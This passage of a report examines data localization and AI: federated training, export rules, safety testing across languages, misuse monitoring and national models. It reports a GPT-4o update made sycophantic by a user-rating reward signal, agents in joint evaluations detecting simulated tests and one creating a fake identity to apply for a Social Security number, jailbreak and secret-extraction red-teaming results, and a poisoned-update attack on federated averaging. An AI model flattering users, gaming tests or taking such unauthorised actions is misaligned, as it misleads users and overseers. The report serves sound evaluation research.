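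Sending a large language model's billions of weights in every round would be slow. Sites can instead freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, reduced the data sent by 98.5% this way.

### How federated models compare

In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) describe the largest federated trial of its time, which covered 71 sites on six continents and 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer. They trained a model to outline tumors on scans, starting from one trained on 231 public cases. At hospitals that took no part in training, the new model's outlines matched the experts' 15–27% better than the starting model's did, depending on the part of the tumor.

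But more sites didn't always help. A version trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites did about as well as the final model. The final model also did not significantly outperform a combination of four models, each trained by one of the largest sites alone. A few big hospitals may therefore provide most of the benefit, although including smaller ones might still help patients with rare conditions.

Pati and colleagues couldn't compare their model with one trained on all the scans in one place, because nobody had pooled them. Smaller experiments make that comparison, usually by dividing data that researchers already have. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* did so with survey answers from 46,570 people in 27 countries. Li and colleagues had language models find diseases, drugs and the relations between them in clinical notes from different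 American institutions. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of items found with the share of answers that were correct.

| Task and measure | Single site | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey in 27 countries, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Health survey in 27 countries, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Clinical notes, finding medical terms, F1 | – | 0.850 | 0.856 |
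| Clinical notes, finding relations, F1 | 0.648 | 0.860 | – |

The gap between federated and pooled training grew in some cases when Li and colleagues added a third site. On notes from the Boston hospital, the federated model scored 0.803 at finding medical terms, while the pooled model scored 0.840.

Pooling data sometimes adds little. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, trained models on 122,251 intensive care stays from three health systems. Federated training performed almost as well as pooled training, with most of the gains in the first five to ten rounds. But pooled training was only modestly better than training on a site's complete local records. Combining sites helped most where local data were scarce, so a small country that isolates its records probably loses more than India or China would.

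*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Sherpa.ai, 2026) reports that federated fine-tuning performed nearly as well as training on pooled data and better than training at a single institution, on both medical questions and financial texts. Sherpa.ai sells federated training software, and it simulated the institutions by dividing up existing datasets. The financial tasks involved classifying text, so the results provide little evidence about detecting fraud in payment data that must stay in India.

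Differences in language make federated training harder. *Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2024) split French, Italian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian text among sites and trained small models of 250 million parameters. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Ordinary federated training scored 153 and pooled training scored 72. The paper's own method, which keeps some layers partly specific to each site, scored 80. Models trained at one site scored 45 on text like their own, but would probably do worse on other text. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned medical language models across sites whose data differed in language and found that federated training improved accuracy.

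### Leaks, bad labels and sabotage

Keeping the records at each site does not guarantee privacy, because someone who sees a site's update can sometimes reconstruct part of its records. Sites can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which limits the size of each update and adds random noise. But the noise can make the model much worse. When Iacob and colleagues added it at two sites in an English-language experiment, the perplexity (lower is better) of a model trained with ordinary federated training rose from 107 to 725. With their own method, it rose from 74 to 102.

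Sites also differ in ways that averaging cannot fix. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, three hospitals trained a model for 50 rounds, and further rounds improved the results at some hospitals while worsening them at others. A good average result can hide poor results at individual sites. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* tested tumor models at 32 institutions and found that they worked well on average but failed on some institutions' data.

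Nobody can check all the training data for mistakes. Pati and colleagues found some mislabeled scans only after training, when they investigated why the model scored poorly at certain sites. The errors at one of these sites didn't seem to harm the shared model, but a rarer mistake could have escaped notice.

A dishonest site could do more damage. In the example, the Saudi hospitals could force the shared weight to 8 by reporting a value of 62, since 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 62 = 8. They could also claim to have 90,000 records, which would move the weight to 5. A coordinator would probably notice the 62, unless the sites used secure aggregation, a form of encryption that protects patients from a prying coordinator by revealing only the combined update.

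### Do trained weights count as exported data?

Regulators have not settled whether sending a model abroad also exports the personal data it learned from. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, including through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Under the opinion, regulators should judge this case by case and consider every extraction method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

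Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more permissive position in July 2024. It argued that large language models do not store personal data, so keeping a model on a server does not count as processing such data. Under that view, exporting the model would not export its training records, although the company could still have broken the law when training it.

The Board's test could also apply to federated updates. An update from one small clinic may reveal more about a patient than the finished model, because nobody has yet averaged it with other sites' updates. If the update failed the test, sending it from Paris to a coordinator in Toronto would presumably count as a transfer under the GDPR, even though the patient records never left the clinic.

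The authorities in Saudi Arabia, India, China and Russia don't appear to have published comparable positions. A hospital in Shanghai would face a particular risk because it might have to count every patient whose data someone could extract from the update. The safest course is to ask the regulator before training starts.

### What happens to users' feedback

Companies improve chatbots partly by learning which answers people prefer. Users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and paid raters choose the better of two answers. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments, then fine-tune the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

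These signals can noticeably change a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

If users' conversations cannot leave their country, those users may have less influence on the shared model. Suppose people in Jeddah keep rejecting a chatbot's answers because it misunderstands the local dialect. The company could export the number of complaints without much legal risk, but its engineers could not tell from that number what went wrong. They would need to read the conversations inside the country, hire Saudi raters, or train a local adapter. Each option costs money, so a company might not bother in a small market. No published study seems to have measured how much worse this makes a chatbot.

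Federated training could include the feedback without moving the conversations. Its averaging rule would give the most weight to the countries with the most users, unless the company increased the weight of small countries.

Data residency by itself probably removes little feedback, since by default OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' conversations wherever it stores them.

### The United States starts restricting exports

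The United States long opposed data localization abroad, and in 2019 it complained about India's rules. It softened its position in October 2023 by withdrawing support for World Trade Organization proposals to protect free data flows. Baker McKenzie describes the limits that followed as the country's first restrictions on sending data abroad. A law that took effect in June 2024 banned data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

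A broader Justice Department rule, in effect since 8 April 2025, limits access to bulk sensitive data about Americans by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by people and companies tied to them. Health or financial data count as bulk when they cover more than 10,000 people within 12 months. The threshold is 1,000 people for biometric data such as voiceprints and 100 for human genomes.

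American companies may not sell or license such data to these buyers. They may give a vendor, employee or investor from those countries access to data other than human genomes if they follow federal security requirements. The rule covers even anonymized and encrypted data, so it is stricter in that respect than the GDPR. It doesn't require companies to store data in the United States, and they can still export it to most of the world. If they sell bulk data to a buyer in Canada, for example, the contract must forbid the buyer to resell it to a restricted country.

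In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health also barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled databases, which include genetic and health records. The policy prevents a team in Beijing, for example, from testing its model on those records.

In one Justice Department example, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and licenses it to the parent company. The license is illegal if the chatbot can reproduce those records and the subsidiary knew or should have known it could. A developer that wants to license such a model to a Chinese customer therefore has a strong reason to test first whether the model reveals its training data.

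## Do these laws make models harder to test and monitor?

Data localization laws probably do little to hinder safety testing before a model's release, because testers mostly write their own prompts. But the laws can hinder monitoring after release, which depends on records of what users typed. No published study seems to have measured how much misuse providers miss as a result.

### What testers need

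| What a tester needs | Personal data in it | Would a localization law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Whatever the model has memorized | Unsettled |
| Technical information, such as earlier test results | Little, except in samples of training data | Rarely |
| Test prompts | Usually none | Only if testers use real records or conversations |
| The model's answers | Occasional details about real people | Rarely |
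| Records of use: conversations, account details, IP addresses, payments | Nearly always | Yes |
| Incident reports | Often the names of users and victims | Yes, unless someone removes the personal details |

Testing a model before release mainly requires access to the model, information about it, enough time, and resources such as computing budgets. The European Union's code of practice promises outside testers all four, according to a comparison of eight AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades them on safety. None of these requires users' records.

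The code also stops companies from storing or analyzing testers' prompts and the model's answers without permission. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that they neither log nor keep this material, which protects the testers' methods. A thorough test before release may therefore leave no log for a localization law to cover. Time is a more obvious constraint on testing. OpenAI said no outside tester had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before release.

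### Tests that cross borders

The UK AI Security Institute (2026) belongs to an international network of ten government bodies that develop ways to test AI. The others represent Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. Saudi Arabia, India, China and Russia are not members.

Nine of the ten took part in two joint exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports on tests of chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has also run two red-teaming events, in which people try to make models misbehave. It describes them in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) and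 a second report (IMDA, 2026).

| Exercise | Testers | Languages | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, chatbots | Nine members | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language |
| Network, agents | Nine members | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools |
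| Singapore, late 2024 | 54 experts from nine Asian countries | English and eight regional languages | SEA-LION, Claude 3.5, Aya, Llama 3.1 | Prompts the testers wrote |
| Singapore, January 2026 | More than 80 experts from 14 Asian countries | English and 12 regional languages | SEA-LION v4, Gemma 3 | Simulated apps with invented secrets |

None of these exercises needed users' records. For the chatbot tests, network members translated existing English prompts into nine languages, and Singapore ran the tests. Japan and Australia then repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. The prompts are now public. A few answers contained details about real people. When testers asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, one model switched to English and gave the actress Reese Witherspoon's date of birth, a fact that localization laws are unlikely to restrict.

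Human judges found 85.1% of one chatbot's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%, but English did worse on privacy. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was the weakest area. Vij and colleagues based these results on a single run in each language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the exercise also included more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 tasks for agents.

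Agents did much worse on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. One agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but only one of the two was consistently safer in it.

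Agents can sometimes tell that a test is simulated, a weakness that real records might fix. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English-language runs in which an agent seemed to detect that its surroundings were artificial. One agent created a fake identity and applied for a Social Security number, then warned the user to use such simulations responsibly. If testers used real mailboxes or customer files to make their tests more convincing, localization laws would also affect testing before release.

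China and India sent experts to Singapore's two events. In 2024 the experts looked for cultural stereotypes. They submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335. Of the successful attempts, 86% needed only one prompt and about 69% were in regional languages, though IMDA notes that the testers' fluency influenced the second figure. In 2026 the experts tried to extract secrets that the organizers had hidden in apps. The apps were usually less secure in regional languages. For one type of attack, the success rate rose from 22% in English to 53% in regional languages, but for another it fell from 38% to 26%.

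### How providers detect misuse

Once a model is public, a provider typically looks for misuse in four steps:

1. Automated filters score users' prompts and the model's answers.
2. Software links suspicious accounts that share a payment card, an IP address or nearly identical prompts.
3. Staff read some of the conversations.
4. The provider bans accounts and may warn victims, other companies or the police.

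Misuse often crosses borders. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organizations around the world. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The report doesn't show whether Anthropic needed to compare logs from different countries.

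A simple calculation illustrates why comparing them might help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that about 100 accounts a day in each of four countries normally use a phrase that also appears in a common scam. A fraud group then adds 20 accounts in each country. If the normal count varies randomly, its standard deviation is about the square root of its average. An analyst who can see only one country finds 120 accounts, which is

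(120 − 100) / √100 = 2

standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce such a day about three times in a hundred. An analyst who can see all four countries finds 480 accounts instead of the usual 400, which is

(480 − 400) / √400 = 4

standard deviations above normal. Chance would produce that on fewer than one day in 10,000.

The provider could recover this lost signal without exporting any conversations if each national office sent headquarters its daily count, which identifies nobody. But counts would not show that the same payment card had opened accounts in all four countries. To find that out, the provider would have to compare card numbers or codes derived from them, and privacy law often treats such codes as personal data.

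### Logs that stay in the country

Companies that offer data residency handle abuse monitoring in different ways. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Business customers store their content abroad but keeps safety and abuse-monitoring data in the United States. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, the company kept prompts for abuse review in the customer's region for up to 30 days, and staff based in the European Economic Area reviewed prompts from deployments there. Approved customers could opt out of both the storage and the human review.

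Microsoft's regional arrangement could satisfy many strict export bans. But having reviewers in each region costs more, and they might miss a pattern that spans several regions.

Some products give the provider even less access. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft cloud service that lets customers keep their encryption keys elsewhere, so Microsoft cannot read the stored data. Local companies run some other "sovereign" clouds, and Amazon has moved toward a European cloud isolated from its global systems.

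If a provider cannot read stored conversations, it cannot search them for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack. It could still filter prompts as they arrive, because the model normally has to process readable text. The main loss would be the history that helps investigators link accounts. This is an inference from how the products work, and Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what companies sell without measuring how much abuse providers miss.

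Localization laws are only one reason customers buy these products. Many governments worry about American surveillance or depending on a few American companies. Developers of open-weight models cannot see how their models are used, with or without these laws, because a bank that runs such a model on its own servers sends the developer no logs.

Of the four countries' export rules, China's would obstruct monitoring most today. India's Rule 13 could also obstruct it from May 2027, because the rule can cover both conversations and traffic data, and investigators may need both. Russia's law would obstruct monitoring less if read narrowly, and Saudi Arabia might accept abuse monitoring as part of a company's ordinary operations.

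China's and Russia's rules do little to limit monitoring by the leading American labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their services in either country. The rules could do more to limit monitoring by providers that do operate there, including Chinese companies with users abroad.

### The precedent from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity researchers have studied a similar problem in more detail. In *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) examined how a complete ban on exporting personal data would affect an organization's defenses. They reviewed earlier research and about 200 public comments on European guidance about data transfers, then assessed the 14 security controls in the 2013 edition of ISO 27002, an international standard. They concluded that a ban would impair every control except physical security.

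Their analysis of logging and monitoring applies most directly to AI. Security logs contain usernames, IP addresses and device numbers, all of which European law can treat as personal data. The effect of a ban depends on where the security team works:

- If the team is in the United States and the European Union bans exports, the team can no longer monitor the European systems.
- If the company moves the team to Europe, the team can see everything, but it may be unable to send its findings to the countries that need to act on them. The paper calls this a "black hole effect".
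- If India bans exports as well, no single team can lawfully monitor the whole organization.

The paper also warns that fraudsters can move between regions without their new victims learning who they are, and that security software trained on one country's data is worse at distinguishing attacks from random variation. A companion paper covers specific methods of attack and defense (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures*).

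The figure of 13 out of 14 doesn't measure how much damage a ban would do. A control counts as impaired whether localization adds some paperwork or prevents the company from detecting a break-in. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo say that they identify the direction of effects, not their size, and that opposite effects may exist. For example, extra backups can protect data from loss but also give attackers more places to break in.

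The paper assumes a strict ban and a very broad definition of personal data, but most of the laws in force in the four countries are looser. Its funders included Microsoft, which profits from selling cloud services across borders, although anyone can check the reasoning against the standard. The paper also acknowledges ways to limit the damage. A law could let companies consult foreign experts on problems local staff cannot solve, and some forms of encryption let organizations compare data without revealing it. Large markets such as China can also support more security services of their own.

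AI abuse logs are closely analogous to security logs because they contain much the same identifiers. The analogy is weaker for pre-release tests, which can use invented prompts.

### Filters that depend on the language

Providers could reduce the loss by running the same automated filter in every country and exporting only the totals. That would work well only if the filter applied the same standard everywhere.

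In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested three filters on questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask. They wrote 30 questions in English, translated them into Farsi, and collected answers from three models. Each filter then judged all 180 answers twice, once under an English safety policy and once under its Farsi translation.

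A filter called Glider gave the same answer scores that differed by at least two points, on a scale from 0 to 4, in 78 of the 180 cases (43%). A second filter, based on GPT-5-nano, changed its pass-or-fail verdict in 10% to 21% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. A third, FlowJudge, changed its score by two points or more in only three cases, but it gave nearly everything high marks, so its consistency may only reflect lenient scoring. Its scores were also further from the human scores for Farsi answers than for English ones.

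The sample was small, one person supplied all the human scores, and Glider and FlowJudge ran only once. The results still suggest that a provider should be careful when comparing totals of flagged conversations from different countries. A rise in flagged Farsi conversations might come from how the filter handles Farsi rather than from a change in what users were doing. Local staff could check this by judging a sample of conversations themselves.

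The network's exercises found similar problems with models that grade other models' answers. In the chatbot tests, the automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common cause was that the judge accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In the agent tests, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language, and was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

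### The case for local testers

Native speakers catch failures that automated judges and translated prompts miss, and they know which harms matter locally. At Singapore's 2024 event, the Indian experts prioritized caste, while the South Koreans chose physical appearance. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks for the network's agent tests. Pakzad and Nissani point out that telling political refugees to contact their own country's embassy sounds harmless but could expose them to arrest.

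Local law also affects these tests. Canada's safety institute used Cantonese prompts written for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This mismatch undermined a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

None of this requires data to stay in the country. Speakers of Hindi, Telugu and Mandarin at institutes outside India and China judged the network's tests, and Chinese and Indian experts traveled to Singapore. A national safety institute would benefit from a local copy of a chatbot's logs only if it had legal access to them and enough skilled staff to use them.

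India's government announced such an institute in January 2025, which works through universities and other research groups. IMDA reported that IndiaAI, the government's AI program, wanted to run its own red-teaming exercise in languages beyond Hindi. But the institute does not appear to have published test results comparable to Singapore's. Saudi Arabia's SDAIA has issued ethical principles and guidelines on generative AI, but it does not appear to have published a comparable safety test of several models in Arabic and its dialects.

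China does more testing, but the public can see little of it. Providers must test their chatbots on official question banks, which include many political questions. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had also worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of the industry ministry, on tests of "general safety issues". Z.ai said it gave outside testers a version of its model without safety training, set no limit on the number of queries, and let them publish without its approval once the model was released. These terms are generous, but they are self-reported. The institute found no mention of outside safety testing for DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max or Meta's Llama 4, so secrecy about testing is not limited to countries with strict localization laws.

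## Do localization laws produce sovereign models, and how good are those models?

Localization laws probably don't explain why governments build sovereign models. Switzerland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have trained large models without strict general limits on data exports, while Indonesia and Russia have strict rules and rely heavily on foreign models. Most sovereign models are far behind the leading American ones. China has some of the world's strictest data rules and the strongest open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that localization lowers quality.

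### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a public list of government-backed AI projects. Under the rules in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project must meet three conditions:

- The government supports it with a formal document, such as a grant agreement, and a real contribution, such as money or computing time.
- Its stated aim treats domestic AI as an asset for national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture.
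- It pays for something substantial, which can be computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset.

To count in the CNAS index, a project with a public budget must have received at least $2 million from the government if it is infrastructure, or $250,000 if it is a model or dataset. Where budgets are secret, CNAS staff judge by the project's scale. Projects count only if they began or became public after November 2022. The index doesn't include localization laws, because regulation without investment doesn't count. CNAS also excludes the United States and China, the country with the most data restrictions, from its totals.

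CNAS had counted 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Infrastructure made up 59% of them, models 32% and data 9% (CNAS, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*). Data projects were only 5% of those added in the first half of 2026.

The low share of projects that create training sets is weak evidence that governments don't keep data at home mainly to train national models. If that were their main reason, more of them would presumably be turning the data into training sets. The evidence is weak because the index counts a small text collection and a billion-dollar data center as one project each.

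CNAS estimates that about 40% of the model projects train a model from scratch, but the index's web page lists only 21 out of about 63, or a third. Most of the rest adapt a foreign open-weight model or don't disclose what they used. Three-fifths of the disclosed foreign base models are American. Of the 25 projects that name a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama, putting it ahead of France's Mistral, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

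### Do strict laws and sovereign models go together?

The table compares six places. Indonesia has the most data restrictions after China, by the Digital Trade Integration database's count. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the index's authors, identifies the model on which Indonesia's national model is based.

| Country | Limits on sending data abroad | National model | How developers built it |
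|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Broad local storage and processing rule | Sahabat-AI | On Llama |
| Russia | First storage in Russian databases since 2015 | Yandex's Alice AI | On Qwen |
| Switzerland | Conditional transfers | Apertus | From scratch |
| South Korea | Conditional transfers, with tighter rules for detailed maps | A.X K1 | From scratch |
| United Arab Emirates | Conditional transfers, with tighter rules for health records | K2 Horizon | From scratch |
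| Singapore | Conditional transfers | SEA-LION | First version from scratch, later ones on Llama and Gemma |

South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The UAE's largest K2 Horizon model has about 376 billion parameters. Evidently, neither country needed strict localization to produce its model, and Indonesia's rules were not enough to produce a similar one.

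Governments give other reasons for their projects. In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, Chavez (2024) found that the most common was protecting national languages from models trained mainly on English. Governments also wanted to protect their cultures, attract AI investment and avoid dependence on foreign technology. Australia's national science agency, for instance, warned that foreign models might become "too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed". Chavez suspects that defense and intelligence matter more than governments admit.

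Fear of being cut off seems to have grown, and CNAS cites it as the reason more countries now train from scratch. A government that has downloaded Llama can keep using its copy whatever Meta does, but it can't count on getting the next version. Consensus Drift reports that Meta judged its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba was also signaling a more closed approach.

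The timing in India is also evidence against localization as the main cause of sovereign models. India's largest models launched in February 2026, fifteen months before the country's main localization power can take effect.

A comparison like this can show that a strict law is neither necessary nor sufficient for a capable national model, but it can't rule out that such laws contribute, because the countries are few and differ in wealth, language and access to chips. A government that wants control over data is also likely to want control over AI, so localization laws and national models could appear together without one causing the other.

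Localization could still create demand for models that run inside the country. A bank that is barred from sending its records abroad needs a model on a local server, but an American or Chinese open-weight model can meet that need. Foreign companies can also supply the computing. Abu Dhabi's government bought a $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud partly to keep its sensitive data in the emirate, and the American companies Oracle and Nvidia supply the cloud platform and the chips. A localization law may therefore benefit domestic data centers more than domestic models.

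### Saudi Arabia: from Llama to MiniMax

SDAIA, the agency that supervises Saudi Arabia's data protection law, also built the country's first large Arabic models. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes four of them. The team built three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, by training Llama 2 further, and trained the fourth, with 7 billion, from scratch.

ALLaM's natural Arabic text came from web pages, news, books, Wikipedia and audio transcripts. This suggests that control over Saudi data did not give developers a special corpus, since ALLaM would be a likely place to find one. SDAIA gathered 270 billion tokens of natural Arabic and added another 270 billion by machine-translating English. The version of ALLaM trained from scratch first learned from 4 trillion tokens of English, then from 1.2 trillion tokens that were 55% English, so natural Arabic made up only about 5%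 of its pretraining data.

More Arabic training data would not necessarily have helped. Bari and colleagues tried six mixtures of Arabic and English in short training runs, and the mixture with 45% Arabic did best on exam questions in the two languages. A Saudi developer limited to domestic text would probably have built a worse model, even for Saudi users.

Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, took over the ALLaM model in May 2025. It built a 34-billion-parameter version from scratch, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. HUMAIN (2025) presented the chatbot based on this version as a step toward sovereign AI. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* reports a test in which three AI judges scored 115 of the chatbot's answers to 23 prompts. The scores were high, but the test was too small to rank the model against leading models.

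Humain then commissioned its largest model, humain-m3, from the Shanghai company MiniMax and released it in September 2026. The model has 428 billion parameters and builds on MiniMax's M3, with further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* (2026) relays Humain's report that the model averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic tests and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

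Middle East AI News (2026) reports that Humain plans to publish the weights after safety training and is still developing ALLaM. Humain has also agreed to develop models with Mistral, a deal worth hundreds of millions of euros. Saudi Arabia still depends on foreign suppliers, though it has spread that dependence over several of them.

The best recent comparison of Arabic skills is in *Jais 3* (2026), a UAE report by the team behind the Jais family of Arabic models. The team tested its own models alongside Saudi, Chinese and American ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests: ArabicMMLU, a set of school and university exam questions; mathematics questions from the Saudi university aptitude test; and questions on whether statements agree with Islamic scripture.

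| Model | Developer's country | Exams | Mathematics | Scripture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | Saudi Arabia | 71.2 | 38.4 | 78.4 |
| Jais-3-7B | UAE | 85.2 | 96.4 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | China | 80.9 | 97.3 | 59.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | China | 86.4 | 97.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 89.1 | 98.6 | 84.9 |
| Jais-3-375B | UAE | 89.3 | 98.4 | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | United States | 90.0 | 98.2 | 83.6 |
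| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 93.9 | 98.6 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | United States | 95.6 | 99.0 | 72.3 |

ALLaM-7B is far behind on the exams and the mathematics, but it beats two of the three American models on scripture. The scripture test had only 231 questions after the Jais team removed flawed ones, so ALLaM's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is ten answers. On a test of Islamic inheritance law, which requires calculation as well as religious knowledge, ALLaM scored 31% and GPT-5.6 Sol almost 99%.

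The comparison puts ALLaM at a disadvantage in some ways, because SDAIA released this version in early 2025 and it lacks the step-by-step reasoning that newer models use, which matters most in mathematics. *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*, the model's description page, confirms that SDAIA trained it from scratch. The Jais team also has an interest in the ranking, although where licenses allowed, it published its test code and the questions it had removed. The American models were no longer the newest when the report appeared in November 2026, so the gap to the best available model was probably larger than the table shows.

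ALLaM compared better with models of its own time. *Jais 2* (2026), an earlier report by the same team, scored models' free-form answers to Arabic questions for correctness, helpfulness and other qualities. ALLaM-7B got 53.2 out of 100, compared with 47.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 58.6 for Jais 2's own 8-billion-parameter model. A newer Qwen model of similar size now beats ALLaM-7B by almost ten points on the exams above, although the tests differ, so the two sets of scores don't measure progress directly. A national model can lose a language advantage quickly if its owner doesn't keep improving it.

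### India: trained at home, with public computing power

Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. It trained both from scratch in India on computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission. In April, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave the larger model 18 points and the smaller one 12 on an index that combines several tests (*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). Sarvam's previous model, based on Mistral Small, got 8.

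The models built without a foreign base model did better, though they are newer and the larger one has more than four times as many parameters. They still lagged far behind the leading models, and CNAS judged in August that this was true of every sovereign model trained from scratch.

Sarvam's own results are more flattering. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* reports that the model scores 98.6 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and wins 90% of direct comparisons in Indian languages. A model can do well on mathematics and still do poorly on a broader index. The claim about Indian languages matters more for a national model, but outsiders would have to repeat the comparisons to confirm it.

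The larger model's corpus contains 12 trillion tokens of computer code, mathematics, web pages and multilingual text. Sarvam AI says that a "substantial portion" covers the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, but doesn't give a percentage. The company trained the smaller model on more text, 16 trillion tokens, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). Its chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, told reporters there was "no data dependency" on others. India's localization rules can't have supplied much of this text, since they cover payment and other records that are of little use for training a general model.

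Sarvam still uses foreign models where they suit it. Its translation system for India's 22 official languages is adapted from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Kumar says in Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* that Gemma splits Indian text into fewer tokens, which makes the languages easier to learn and the system cheaper to run. That explanation appears in Google's marketing, but Sarvam's choice shows that a company able to train a model from scratch may not find it worthwhile for every product.

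BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, also trains from scratch and releases its weights. It presented its Param2 model at the same Delhi summit where Sarvam presented its models. Independent scores for Param2 are hard to find, so it is unclear how good it is compared with Sarvam's models.

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. It is also one of the few places with working programs for computing, models and data. Subsidized chips explain Sarvam's models more directly than any restriction on data exports does.

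### Russia: strict rules and Chinese weights

Most of Russia's large models start from Alibaba's Qwen. The independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe investigated the five main models, and bne IntelliNews reported its findings in *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Sberbank | GigaChat | Trained in Russia, with a design "inspired" by DeepSeek V3 |
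| Yandex | Alice AI | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Bank | T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B |
| MTS, a phone company | Cotype | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Wildberries, an online retailer | BerryLM | A Qwen model |

Yandex confirms this dependence in its documentation, reporting that a full training cycle starting from Qwen's weights took about a tenth of the time it would have taken from random weights. Alibaba had chosen the corpus used to train Qwen, so Russia's rules on storing its citizens' data had no influence on most of what Yandex's model learned.

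GigaChat is the closest thing Russia has to a fully domestic model. The version Sberbank released in November 2025 has 702 billion parameters, more than South Korea's A.X K1. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks, but the newspaper's test wasn't a standard benchmark, so it doesn't show how far GigaChat trails the leading models.

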